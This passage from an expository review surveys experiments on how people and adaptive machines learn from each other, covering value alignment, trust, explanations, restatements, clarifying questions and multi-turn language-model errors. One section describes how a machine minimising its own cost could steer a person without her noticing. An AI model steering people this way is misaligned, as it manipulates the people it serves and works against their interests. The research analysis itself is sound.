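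*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) measured two of these kinds of agreement in the same experiment. Participants commanded three robot scouts that had to cross an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts had four goals, which were saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. Each participant saw percentages showing how much each goal mattered (time might count most, for example). The scouts weren't given these percentages and began with 25% for each goal.

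In each round, each of the three scouts proposed a route, which the participant accepted or rejected. The scouts then updated their estimate of the percentages and moved. They could make only one set of proposals per round, so participants could not steer them by rejecting routes until the right one appeared.

The scouts learned in two steps. First, they assumed that an accepted route probably served the participant's goals better than a rejected one. Second, they assumed that the participant was trying to teach them, so they also drew inferences from her choice of that combination of answers over the other seven. Fisac and colleagues described this kind of pragmatic inference.

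The researchers also had the scouts always propose the plan that looked best on their current estimate. If all three ignored the devices, a participant who cared about devices could see what the scouts had got wrong. A learner often learns most by asking about a plan it is unsure of, but a strange proposal could give the participant a false idea of the scouts' priorities and make them seem unreliable.

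All the scouts learned in the same way, but three groups of participants saw different amounts of explanation. The first group saw only the proposed routes. The second also saw a brief reason, for example that a route was among the best 1% for saving time. The third saw all of this plus a fuller explanation of what the route would sacrifice and how the scouts' estimates were changing. The analysis included 45 people in each group, who played about 16 rounds on average.

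To measure agreement, Yuan and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. Four goals form six pairs, so if there are no ties,

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ 6.

A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and unrelated rankings average about 0. If the scouts get only the order of the two least important goals wrong, they score (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. The measure ignores the size of the percentages. Scouts that estimated 40, 30, 20 and 10 would score 1 even if the true figures were 85, 10, 4 and 1, although scouts using the true figures would behave quite differently.

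The researchers first compared the scouts' estimate with the participant's real goals. By the end of the game, *τ* was about 0.2 for the group that saw only proposals, 0.4 for the group with brief explanations and 0.5 for the group with full ones, so the scouts put roughly 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs in the right order. Both groups with explanations taught the scouts better than the group without them, and the gap appeared within the first quarter of the game. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.

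Every second time the scouts made proposals, participants also used sliders to guess the scouts' current estimate, and the researchers compared these guesses with the actual estimate. People who saw only proposals guessed no better at the end of the game than at the beginning, even though they had accepted and rejected routes for about 15 rounds and the scouts had learned something from them. Both groups that received explanations improved, and full explanations worked better than brief ones in the second half of the game.

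Part of this result may come from the test's design. A participant who assumed that the scouts had learned her goals perfectly could copy the percentages on her screen into the sliders. Her score would then equal the scouts' accuracy, which was higher in the groups with explanations. Copying can't easily explain the advantage of full explanations over brief ones, because the scouts learned about equally well in those two groups. But full explanations described the scouts' changing estimates, so participants who received them had partly been told the answer.

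Understanding the scouts better didn't make people significantly better teachers. Yuan and colleagues suggest that participants may have been too busy with the rest of the game to use the extra detail, or that accepting and rejecting routes was too crude a way to express what they knew. With only eight possible answers in a round, someone could often find the best one without knowing much about the scouts. Games with full explanations also took longer, averaging 32 minutes compared with 22 or 23 for games with brief ones.

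Explanations also made no detectable difference to trust. When asked how confident they were in the scouts and how likely the scouts were to cause harm, the three groups answered similarly. The scouts always reached their destination and rarely made serious mistakes, so participants may have had little reason to distrust them, whether or not they understood them.

The experiment shows that a robot can learn from a person while she learns about the robot, and that corrections alone may not be enough to teach her about it. It doesn't show that pragmatic inference helped, because every scout used it. The researchers also left the effect on task performance for future work. They excluded 13 people whose agreement scores were outliers, which may have made the differences between the groups look clearer than they were.

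### Does adopting a person's priorities earn trust?

A group at the University of Michigan and its collaborators tested whether people trust a robot more if it learns and adopts their priorities. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023), participants searched 40 sites in a simulated town where gunmen might be hiding. Before each site, they saw an estimate of the danger and a recommendation to send in an armoured robot first or go in without it. Sending it took about 15 seconds, but participants who met a gunman without it lost 5 points of health. There was no right balance between health and time, so each person could set their own.

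Every participant completed three missions, each with a different version of the recommending system. The first version assumed the person shared its priorities. The second learned the person's priorities and used them to predict what the person would do, but still pursued its own. The third learned the person's priorities and adopted them.

The system learned by watching whether people followed its advice. It assumed that someone with trust *t* would follow a recommendation with probability

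*t* + (1 − *t*)*q*,

where *q* is the chance that they would have chosen that action anyway. Suppose the system recommends going in unprotected, which someone who wants to save time would choose 70% of the time and someone who wants to protect her health would choose 10% of the time. If *t* is 0.6, the first person follows the advice with a probability of 0.88 and the second with a probability of 0.64. Following it is therefore only 1.4 times as likely from the person who wants to save time, while rejecting it is three times as likely from the person who wants to protect her health.

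When *t* is 0.9, a rejection is as informative as before, but the person who wants to save time is only 1.07 times as likely as the other to follow the advice. On this model, a system learns less from people's agreement the more they trust it.

The researchers ran two experiments. In the first, the system began with a good estimate of people's priorities, based on earlier participants from the same population. In the second, it began with no information about whether people preferred to save health or time. The table gives the averages. Performance combines the health and time left at the end, weighted by the participant's stated priorities.

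| | Didn't learn | Learned but kept its own priorities | Adopted the person's priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting estimate (30 people)** | | | |
| Trust during the mission (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on it (1–7) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Performance (0–100) | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No starting information (24 people)** | | | |
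| Trust during the mission (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on it (1–7) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Performance (0–100) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the system began with a good estimate, adopting the person's priorities made no significant difference to trust, agreement, workload or performance. The only significant effect was that people were less inclined to rely on the system that adapted than on the one that didn't learn. Bhat and colleagues suggest that even small adjustments made the adapting system seem less predictable. That is plausible and fits the older warning that people may resist a machine that keeps adapting to them. But the effect was the only significant one among seven measures, so it could be due to chance.

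Without starting information, people trusted the adaptive system much more, followed more of its advice and found the task less frustrating. They also felt they performed better, but their measured performance did not improve significantly. With only 24 people and widely varying scores, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit.

Performance was probably similar because participants could already see the danger and the time each option would take, so they made much the same decisions whatever the system advised. The adaptive system mostly learned to recommend what they would have done anyway. Its advice served their priorities better, so in one sense it deserved more trust, but a system that people trust because its advice matches their own choices may not improve their decisions.

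Adaptation may also have looked good in the second experiment because the other two versions were poor. In a 12-person study, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), the versions that kept their own priorities took them from the same uninformed starting point. In the group's simulations, giving health and time equal weight made going in unprotected the better choice on average at any level of danger, but most people in the experiments cared more about health. Trust averaged 0.73 for the system that started with a good estimate and didn't learn, at least as high as for the adaptive system that started without one. The comparison is loose because the participants were different, but the result is consistent with a well-chosen fixed system being able to match an adaptive one.

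The 12-person study also found that people trusted the adaptive system most, though not every comparison with the other two systems was significant. The researchers were still collecting data at the time, so the later group of 24 may include the same people. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports the 24-person experiment again with the same figures, so it adds no human evidence.

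In the simulations, mismatched priorities reduced trust in the system much more when danger was common than when it was rare. But even with shared priorities, trust stayed low when the simulated person and the system were both extremely cautious, because the person judged each recommendation by its outcome. Every time she sent in the armoured robot and found nobody there, the advice seemed to have wasted her time, even if it had been sensible given the risk.

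### Where joint adaptation settles

In these experiments the machine was trying to serve the person, or at least had similar aims. When two learners have different aims, it is harder to predict where they will end up. *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden) points out that a single learner that settles is guaranteed to have found at least a local optimum, meaning no small change would improve the result. That guarantee no longer holds when each learner's result depends on what the other does.

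The same researchers studied the problem with a simple game in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023). A participant moved a cursor left or right to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position, *h*, and on a number chosen by the machine, *m*, which the participant couldn't see. The costs were

person: ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − (1/3)*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125

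machine: ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*.

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments, each with a different group of 20 people. The person's cost is lowest at *h* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.7, and the machine's is lowest when both are 0, so no single pair of values minimizes both costs.

In the first, the machine repeatedly moved *m* towards the value that was best for it given the current *h*. For this cost function, that value is *h* itself, so the rule was

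new *m* = (1 − *α*)*m* + *αh*,

with *α* setting the speed. When *α* was 0, the machine stayed at −0.2. The person's best reply to any fixed *m* is *m*/3 − 2/15, which is also −0.2. This is a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. When *α* was 1, the machine copied the cursor at once. The person was then effectively choosing both numbers, and the best choice was 0.2. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side leads and takes the other's response into account.

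Participants ended up close to the predicted points at the machine's slowest and fastest learning speeds, and moved from the first point to the second as the speed increased. A machine that learns very fast is in one way as easy to deal with as a static one, because it always responds to the same cursor position in the same way. Participants could take advantage of that response without knowing what it was.

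In the other two experiments, the machine followed a rule for responding to the cursor and revised the rule between trials. In the second experiment, it made a small change to *m*, measured how far the participant's cursor moved in response, and then chose the best rule for someone who responds that way. In the third, it tried two slightly different rules, compared its own costs under each, and moved towards the one with the lower cost. The table shows the outcome that theory predicts for each kind of machine, with costs calculated from the two formulas.

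| What the machine does | Predicted *h* and *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed at −0.2 | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copies the cursor at once | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Models the person's response | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Tests which rule lowers its own cost | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

When the machine modelled the person's response, it did worse and the person did better. In the third experiment, the machine's final costs were not significantly different from the lowest possible. It didn't need to estimate the person's goal, only to compare the results of its own rules.

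Chasnov and colleagues prove that these predictions are correct for this pair of cost functions if the person always finds the best reply to the machine's current rule. They also prove that the second machine's revisions converge if they start close enough to the predicted rule. They do not prove that people in general find the best reply. The experiments test that assumption in a one-dimensional task where people could see their cost change continuously.

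The results mostly fitted the predictions. In the second experiment, the machine's rule changed as expected, but the shift in the cursor and the machine's number was not statistically significant. In the third, the cursor and the machine's number moved to the predicted point, but the machine's final rule differed significantly from the predicted one. Each experiment had 20 people, so a result could be some way from its prediction even if the difference was not statistically significant.

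Participants did not report what they thought the machine was doing, so the study provides little evidence about their understanding or trust. But the third experiment shows how hard it could be to notice being steered by a machine. At every stage, the participant's best move was still to shorten the bar as far as the machine's current rule allowed. The screen showed the square root of the cost, so as the predicted cost rose from 0.080 to 0.096, the shortest bar a participant could achieve would have grown by only about 10% over 20 trials.

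## What should the machine show the operator between rounds?

The people who played the cost game saw only the height of a bar, but designers can show operators more. After the drone operator types "search near the river", the software could display the map alone, or it could add a restatement of her request, an explanation of the rule it followed or a question about something she left out. Each reply can expose a different mistake in her mental model.

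| Reply | What the drone might display | Mistaken belief it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Bare result | The shaded strip | "This plan will cover the flats." |
| Restatement | "Search within 100 metres of the water, both banks, full length of the river" | "It knows I mean the part below the footbridge." |
| Explanation of the rule | "'Near' means twice the river's width, up to 100 metres" | "'Near' always means 100 metres." |
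| Question | "Which bank?" | "My instruction already settles which bank to search." |

A bare result can show the operator that she predicted the wrong output, but only for the request she made. It can also hide a misunderstanding. If the map starts at the footbridge, the strip looks the same whether or not the software limited the search to the part below the footbridge. A restatement would reveal the difference, though it wouldn't help her predict what "near" will mean at a lake.

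An explanation of the rule covers places she hasn't tried, so she might not need the test at the narrow stream. But it has to be accurate, because a false explanation could leave her more confident in a wrong model than the map alone would. A question from the software shows her something her request left open, but if it asks only about the bank, she can't conclude that it has understood everything else.

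### Restating a request in words that work

Some wrong results look plausible. In one task from *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023), participants used a spreadsheet of Super Bowl results to find out how many times the city of New Orleans had won. They typed requests in ordinary English, and a language model turned each one into code, which ran without being shown to them. For some participants, the code counted the games New Orleans had hosted instead, and the resulting number didn't show what the code had counted.

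Half of the 24 participants also saw the code translated back into plain steps, such as "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans" and "count". They could edit the steps and submit them as their next request. One participant noticed immediately that the system had used the host city and redirected it to the column of winners. The tool showed the other half no restatement, but prompted them to break the task into steps, specify the type of output they wanted and avoid terms that required background knowledge.

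Liu and colleagues distinguish this kind of restatement from an explanation, which could be a summary of the code or a diagram, because a restatement has to work as a command that produces the same result when the user sends it back. It therefore gives people an example of wording the system can handle for something they wanted to do. Seven of the 12 people who saw restatements picked up vocabulary or phrasing from them.

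The restatements didn't make people faster. All participants completed all three tasks, in an average of 32 minutes 38 seconds with restatements and 27 minutes 51 seconds without them (*p* = 0.13). On the third task, people with restatements made an average of 4.5 requests before reaching a solution, compared with 2.4 for the others, but this difference wasn't significant either. Participants thought aloud as they worked, so the times are a poor guide to ordinary use.

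People who saw restatements did revise their requests differently. The third task was to find houses that met three criteria, and the code often checked only one or two. People who saw restatements were better at recognising such a partial answer and building on it. Across all tasks, they moved on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 times in the other group.

The paper reports very strong evidence that the groups used different strategies (*p* = 7.1 × 10⁻⁷), but its test treats the comparison group's counts as exact. Allowing for chance variation in both groups gives a *p* of about 0.006. Even that overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats several revisions by the same person as independent.

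The language model was Codex, which is now old, and learning a system's vocabulary is probably less useful with current models. Restatements would still help with the New Orleans mistake, because even a better model can choose the wrong column, and the user can't detect that from a single number.

### Explanations that people can correct

A restatement describes one request, so people who want to predict the next result need to know the rule. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built an email program that explained its rule and let people change it. The program sorted messages into hockey and baseball by combining evidence much as the drone operator did when she tested the meaning of "near":

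odds of hockey = (hockey messages ÷ baseball messages) × (chance of each word in a hockey message ÷ its chance in a baseball message).

The program calculates the odds that a message is about hockey rather than baseball by multiplying two ratios. The first compares the number of messages already in each folder. The second compares how common a word is in hockey and baseball messages, multiplied together for all the words the program considers. Suppose the folders are the same size and a new message contains one informative word, which is four times as common in hockey messages. The odds are 4:1, so the program's confidence that the message is about hockey is 80%. If the hockey folder held three times as many messages as the baseball folder, the odds would be 12:1 and the confidence would be 92%.

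For each message, the program showed the words that had influenced its decision and a chart of the folder sizes. People could add or remove words and drag a bar to give a word more weight. Raising a word's bar had the same effect as adding imaginary occurrences of that word to one of the folders.

The researchers gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. The program started with ten sorted messages and 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty people could label messages and also see and correct the explanations, while the other 37 could only label messages. The table shows the average results for each group. F1 is a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 when the program puts every message in the right folder.

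| | Explanations and labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the program's selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the program (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

The program began with ten selected words. It became more accurate for people who could correct its explanations than for people who could only label messages, even though the first group labelled about a quarter as many. When the researchers later retrained the program on every word in each person's labelled messages, it was more accurate for the group that had only labelled. Correcting explanations seems most useful when examples are scarce or slow to label. An operator who has plenty of messages and a program that can use every word in them may do better to label as many as possible.

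Each action by the group with explanations improved the selected-word program about twice as much as an action by the other group, but it also took longer. People with explanations made about 108 changes in half an hour, counting both labels and changes to words, or one every 17 seconds. The others labelled a message every 10 seconds, so the difference per action overstates how much time the explanations saved.

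To test people's understanding, the researchers asked how the program would sort some new messages, and why. The groups differed most on words with no obvious connection to the topic, where people who had used explanations scored 6.8 out of 8 and the others 2.8. During the test, the researchers gave only the explanation group a chart of important words like the one in the program. Those participants could read some of the answers from the chart, which may account for part of their advantage and makes the result weaker evidence of what they had learned and remembered.

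Few people in either group understood the effect of folder size. On questions about it, people averaged 1.8 out of 8 with explanations and 0.6 without, and most people in both groups got none right. The relevant chart had been available for every message. People can be given an explanation containing the fact that would correct their mental model and still not notice it or understand why it matters.

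The experiment also can't separate the benefit of seeing an explanation from the benefit of being able to change it. Kulesza and colleagues suspected that explanations would frustrate people who couldn't respond to them, and people in that position did react worst in the later email study by Smith-Renner and colleagues.

### Seeing a policy and changing it

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested these separately with a cooking game in which a person and an AI agent share a small kitchen and earn points by making and delivering soup. The researchers first tried the game with an existing agent. When the human player left ingredients on a central counter for the agent to collect, it froze for most of the game and the team scored 0. When the player stopped using the counter and worked alone,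 as the agent did, the team scored 40. A player could tell from these results that the agent was bad at handovers, but not what would make it pick up an ingredient.

The main experiment had 50 participants in five groups of ten. Each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In the divided kitchen, a barrier separated the players, so they had to pass ingredients to each other. In the open kitchen, they could work independently, but they earned more for soups that combined onions and tomatoes, which were easier to make by sharing ingredients.

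Four groups played with an agent whose policy, the rule that determined its actions, was a decision tree. The tree branched on yes-or-no conditions in the kitchen, such as whether the agent was holding something, and each path ended in a probability for each possible action. The fifth group played with a neural network whose policy they couldn't see. The table shows what happened between rounds and whether each group's scores improved significantly from the first round to the fourth.

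| Between rounds | Agent | Divided kitchen | Open kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player edited the policy and saw the new version | Decision tree | No | Yes |
| The AI retrained itself and the player saw the new policy | Decision tree | No | Yes |
| The player saw the policy, which never changed | Decision tree | No | No |
| The player saw no policy | Decision tree | No | No |
| The player saw no policy | Neural network | No | No |

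In the open kitchen, teams improved when the policy could change between rounds, whether the person or the AI changed it. This is less clear than the table suggests, because the researchers tested each group's improvement separately. A significant improvement in one group of ten and a non-significant one in another don't show that the groups differed. The retraining also lasted only five minutes, and the agent kept its old policy if the new one did worse in simulation, so some players may have had the same policy for several rounds.

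There is better evidence that editing helps. In the last round in the open kitchen, people who could edit the policy scored significantly higher than people who could only look at it. This advantage didn't appear in the divided kitchen.

Seeing the policy without being able to edit it gave no measurable benefit in either kitchen. The comparison is fair because both groups had the same unchanging agent, but with ten people in each group it could have missed a moderate effect. There was also little to see, since the starting tree had just two endpoints in the divided kitchen and three in the open one after the researchers removed redundant branches. Players may have worked out most of such a simple policy by watching the agent, and those who hadn't couldn't use what they learned from the tree to change the agent.

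The neural network group had significantly higher best scores than every other group in the divided kitchen, and than every group except the editors in the open one. But the network was stronger to begin with, averaging 403 points with simulated partners in the divided kitchen and 295 in the open one, compared with 315 and 171 for the decision trees. Because of this gap, the experiment doesn't show that an opaque policy is better for teamwork. Four rounds of editing usually weren't enough to close the gap, although several editors in the divided kitchen beat the network group's best score in the last two rounds.

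A pair of simple programmed agents that shared ingredients in the open kitchen scored 408, and none of the groups scored close to that. Paleja and colleagues conclude that the learned agents were poor collaborators, whether or not people could see how they worked.

People's opinions of the agents mostly followed their scores. In the open kitchen, they trusted the neural network more than the agent that retrained itself or the decision tree they couldn't see. The editors were a partial exception, because their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of people with the stronger network. Having control may have made up for some of their agent's weakness, as it did for imperfect forecasts in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments.

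Players gave the editing interface an average usability score of 58 out of 100, with some rating it above 75 and others below 35. In the open kitchen, people familiar with decision trees improved more than those who weren't. Editing had no time limit, and the researchers surveyed workload after each round but reported no comparison between groups, so it is hard to say how much extra effort the improvement took.

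### Showing a teacher what the robot hasn't learned

Sanneman and Shah (2021) argue in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* that people may struggle to keep track of what a robot has learned about their goals, so the robot should show them its current estimate. It could list the features it considers and the weight of each, or demonstrate the resulting behaviour.

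Sanneman and Shah expected lists to work better for simple goals, and demonstrations when the features are numerous or hard to interpret. They proposed an experiment with four tests of understanding, in which people would describe how the robot makes decisions, select its features and weights from a list, choose the best of several routes, and demonstrate the best route themselves. The last two tests matter because someone could recite the weights and still be unable to predict what the robot will do. They reported no results in that paper, but a later study compared the two kinds of display on a real robot.

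In that study, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, taught a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a table. Their robot learned from demonstrations, in which a person physically guided the arm. Suppose the mug passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The person may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy keeping the mug upright to think about it. In the researchers' model, the effect of a feature on a demonstration depends on

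attention × importance.

If the person doesn't care about a feature or isn't paying attention to it, the product of the two factors is zero, so the robot can't tell indifference from inattention. The method finds features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them, then requests demonstrations that focus on those features.

Twelve people tried three ways of teaching the robot. In one, the robot asked for a demonstration. In another, it first carried the mug along its current best route. In the third, a prompt named the feature it hadn't learned, such as the distance to the laptop, after the words "I am uncertain how to handle". Participants knew that the mug had to stay upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. The researchers made sure that the prompt always named the right feature, so this part of the study didn't test whether the robot could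 identify what it hadn't learned.

On a scale from 0 for the worst of a set of test routes to 1 for the best, the robot's performance fell by 0.018 after unaided demonstrations, fell by 0.016 after people had watched its behaviour, and rose by 0.021 after the prompt named the feature. The gain was small, but naming the feature was significantly better than either of the other methods. People who watched the robot often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

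Most of the benefit seems to have come from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When the prompt named the laptop, the learning software could treat the new demonstrations as strong evidence about the laptop and weak evidence about everything else. Without that weighting, the change after a prompt that named a feature was −0.017, no better than with the other methods. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three sets of demonstrations, the differences between the sets were no longer significant.

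The prompts led people to pay less attention to the features that weren't named, and those features varied more. But the average distance from the named object hardly changed, partly because people understood the prompt in two ways. Some showed the robot how close it could safely get to the laptop, while others kept the arm as far away as possible. A better question would have been "How far from the laptop should I stay?", or the robot could have shown two routes and asked which was better.

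Participants found the three methods about equally demanding. Five preferred to have the feature named, five preferred to watch the robot first and two preferred to teach it unaided. One participant said that knowing exactly what the robot was confused about made them "think a bit more" about how to correct it. As in Yuan and colleagues' study of robot scouts, giving people more information about a learner didn't automatically make their teaching much better.

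### When a question makes people check less

Clarifying questions can also have an unwanted effect on the person who answers them. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before making a recommendation. The others got a recommendation straight away.

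The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance. Each person saw one that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, and one question was whether the person wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. A recommendation could follow the person's answer by suggesting a professional, but break the requirement by suggesting a date too late. Participants could find every planted mistake by comparing the recommendation with their instructions.

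People who had answered questions felt the assistant understood them better and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking its recommendations, made fewer follow-up requests and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including wrong ones. As in other cases, they relied on the assistant more without reporting more general trust in it.

People were also more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered than in a part that none had. If questions drew attention to possible problems, we would expect the opposite. A person who sees that the recommendation follows her answer about the installer may assume that the date is right too. In Clark and Brennan's terms, she treats the whole topic as settled when she and the assistant have established only one point.

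The questions may not have caused all of this. People who answered them also received recommendations that fitted their preferences, and a recommendation that fits well may seem to need less checking. The comparison between parts of a decision has the same problem, since only the parts covered by questions reflected people's answers. Zheng and colleagues studied the questions and the personalised recommendations together because people encounter them together in practice.

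One possible remedy is for the software to restate the whole request after the person answers. After the drone operator answers "east", it could display "east bank, within 300 metres, downstream of the footbridge" beside the map. If the software had left out the footbridge, she would be more likely to notice. The study didn't test this, and people might skim the restatement too.

### What the extra information costs

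Reading takes time, and it can be worth it if it saves enough rounds. Suppose a round takes *T* seconds with the bare result and the operator needs *n* rounds. Extra information adds *s* seconds to each round but reduces the number of rounds to *m*. It saves time overall if

*s* < *T*(*n* − *m*)/*m*.

If the information reduces the number of rounds from six to four, it can lengthen each round by up to half without increasing the total time. For a drone that completes a round in 20 seconds, that allows 10 seconds, enough to read a sentence or two. For a system like Marble that takes ten minutes to build a scene, it allows five minutes. Detailed explanations therefore make most sense when another attempt is slow or expensive.

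The formula leaves out mistakes that the operator wouldn't have noticed. A restatement that saves no rounds may still be worth reading if it stops her from sending the drone to the wrong side of the river. The formula also leaves out what she learns for later tasks, which could justify the time an explanation takes in the first one.

Effort is distinct from time, though the two often go together. Kulesza et al., Liu et al. and Merker et al. all measured workload with a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, and none found a significant difference between people who received extra information and those who didn't. The Liu and Merker studies had only 24 and 12 participants, so they could easily have missed one. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) cites earlier studies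 with mixed results, in which transparency increased workload, reduced it or made little difference.

Sanneman and colleagues varied the amount of detail in two online experiments, with 51 and 47 participants. They showed people how much an AI agent valued different squares on a grid or different colours, and simplified the picture by grouping the squares or colours into one to eight regions. They measured the complexity of each picture in bits. Two equally large regions take one bit to distinguish, and eight take three. They also measured distortion, which is how far the values suggested by the regions were from the true ones.

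A designer can look for the best compromise by maximising

information about the true values − *β* × complexity,

where a larger *β* gives a simpler picture. The same complexity can be much more useful in one picture than in another. If a square's value depends on its distance from a central point, rings around that point will convey it well. The same number of vertical strips will take about as much effort to read but give a poor idea of the values.

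People understood the values less well when distortion was higher. When they ranked features by value, the correlations were −0.83 and −0.97 for the two grids and −0.47 and −0.40 for the two sets of colours. Workload rose with complexity, but less consistently, with a correlation of 0.53 for one grid and between 0.18 and 0.24 in the other three cases. None of those three was significant alone, but the effect was significant when the researchers combined the results within each experiment. So it makes sense to choose the right things to show before adding more detail.

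The drone's software should probably show a one-line restatement of the operator's request beside every map, so she can compare it with what she asked for in a few seconds. When a map surprises her, she could open the rule for "near" and change the distance if she disagrees with it. The software should ask a question only when different answers would lead to different plans. If a cliff rules out the west bank, asking her which bank to search wastes her time and may make her less careful with the rest of the plan.

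## When do further corrections make things worse?

A good restatement or question can help the operator fix a wrong plan, but another round can also spoil a plan that was right. Suppose a system is right a fraction *p* of the time. Another round turns a right answer wrong with probability *b* and a wrong answer right with probability *f*. The share of right answers is then

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f*,

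which is an improvement only if *p* is less than *f*/(*f* + *b*). If *b* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.3, the round takes a system that is right 50% of the time up to 55%, but takes one that is right 80% of the time down to 70%.

Operators who can recognise wrong answers can avoid the loss by asking for another round only after a wrong one. But operators often can't tell when an answer is wrong, and some ways of asking increase *b* or reduce *f*.

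### When early misreadings stay in the conversation

A system that keeps context takes the whole exchange as input, including its own replies. If the drone's software assumes in the first round that the walker stayed on a path, that assumption remains in the input alongside every later instruction from the operator.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how giving a model instructions piece by piece can worsen its answers. They took 600 instructions for six kinds of task and split each into pieces. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Given all this at once, a model can work out that he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the melting rate comes last, the model may already have answered "three hours" and then has to discard that answer.

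Each of 15 language models received the original instruction, all its pieces listed in one message, or the pieces spread over several messages. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece at a time. The table gives the scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test.

| Task | Original instruction | List in one message | Spread over messages |
|---|---|---|---|
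| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models, scores with the list averaged 95% of those with the original instruction, but spreading the pieces out lowered scores by an average of 39%. Rewording the instruction therefore explains little of the loss.

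The researchers ran every conversation ten times, which let them measure a model's best performance separately from its consistency. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Spreading out the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% on average but more than doubled unreliability, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but their success depended much more on chance.

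Laban and colleagues trace the problem to models proposing full answers too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then building on their own wrong attempts. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. Two models that reason at length before answering did no better than the rest.

In a smaller test, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause problems. The researchers conclude that splitting it further matters little, but for GPT-4o the gap between good and bad runs grew from 49 points with two messages to 71 with eight.

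The simulated user only supplied missing requirements, so the study tested input revision more than correction. Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse, because real users can be confused or change their minds. But real users can also notice a false assumption and object to it, and the simulated user did not.

### Do newer models still get lost?

Newer models also lose accuracy when instructions are spread over several messages, though less than older models do. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had measured a drop of 33% in newer models, down from 39% in older ones. In Python programming, some newer models lost only 10% to 20%. The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the 33% figure compares spread-out messages with a single message listing the same information, while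 the 39% figure compares them with the original instruction. Measured against the list, the older models' drop was about 36%.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models of different ages on the same tasks. When the instruction arrived in pieces instead of all at once, GPT-4o's score fell by 19.3 points, Grok 4.5's by 16.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 13.7. Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions but did not have the smallest loss, so a model's performance on a single request only imperfectly predicts how it will handle a conversation.

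They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies caused the problem, by replacing each one with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right answer, this corrected 51% of the wrong answers but made 15% of the right ones wrong. It raised scores by 22 points on calls to software tools and lowered them by 13 on code, perhaps because earlier replies can contain part of a working program as well as bad assumptions. Some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway, but in a check on 40 conversations with one of the models, replacing the replies worked much better than only regenerating the answer.

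Models show a similar decline on real follow-up questions from patients. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on a patient's first question to 59.0 on the next. Part of that fall may have happened because follow-up questions are harder, not because of the earlier turns.

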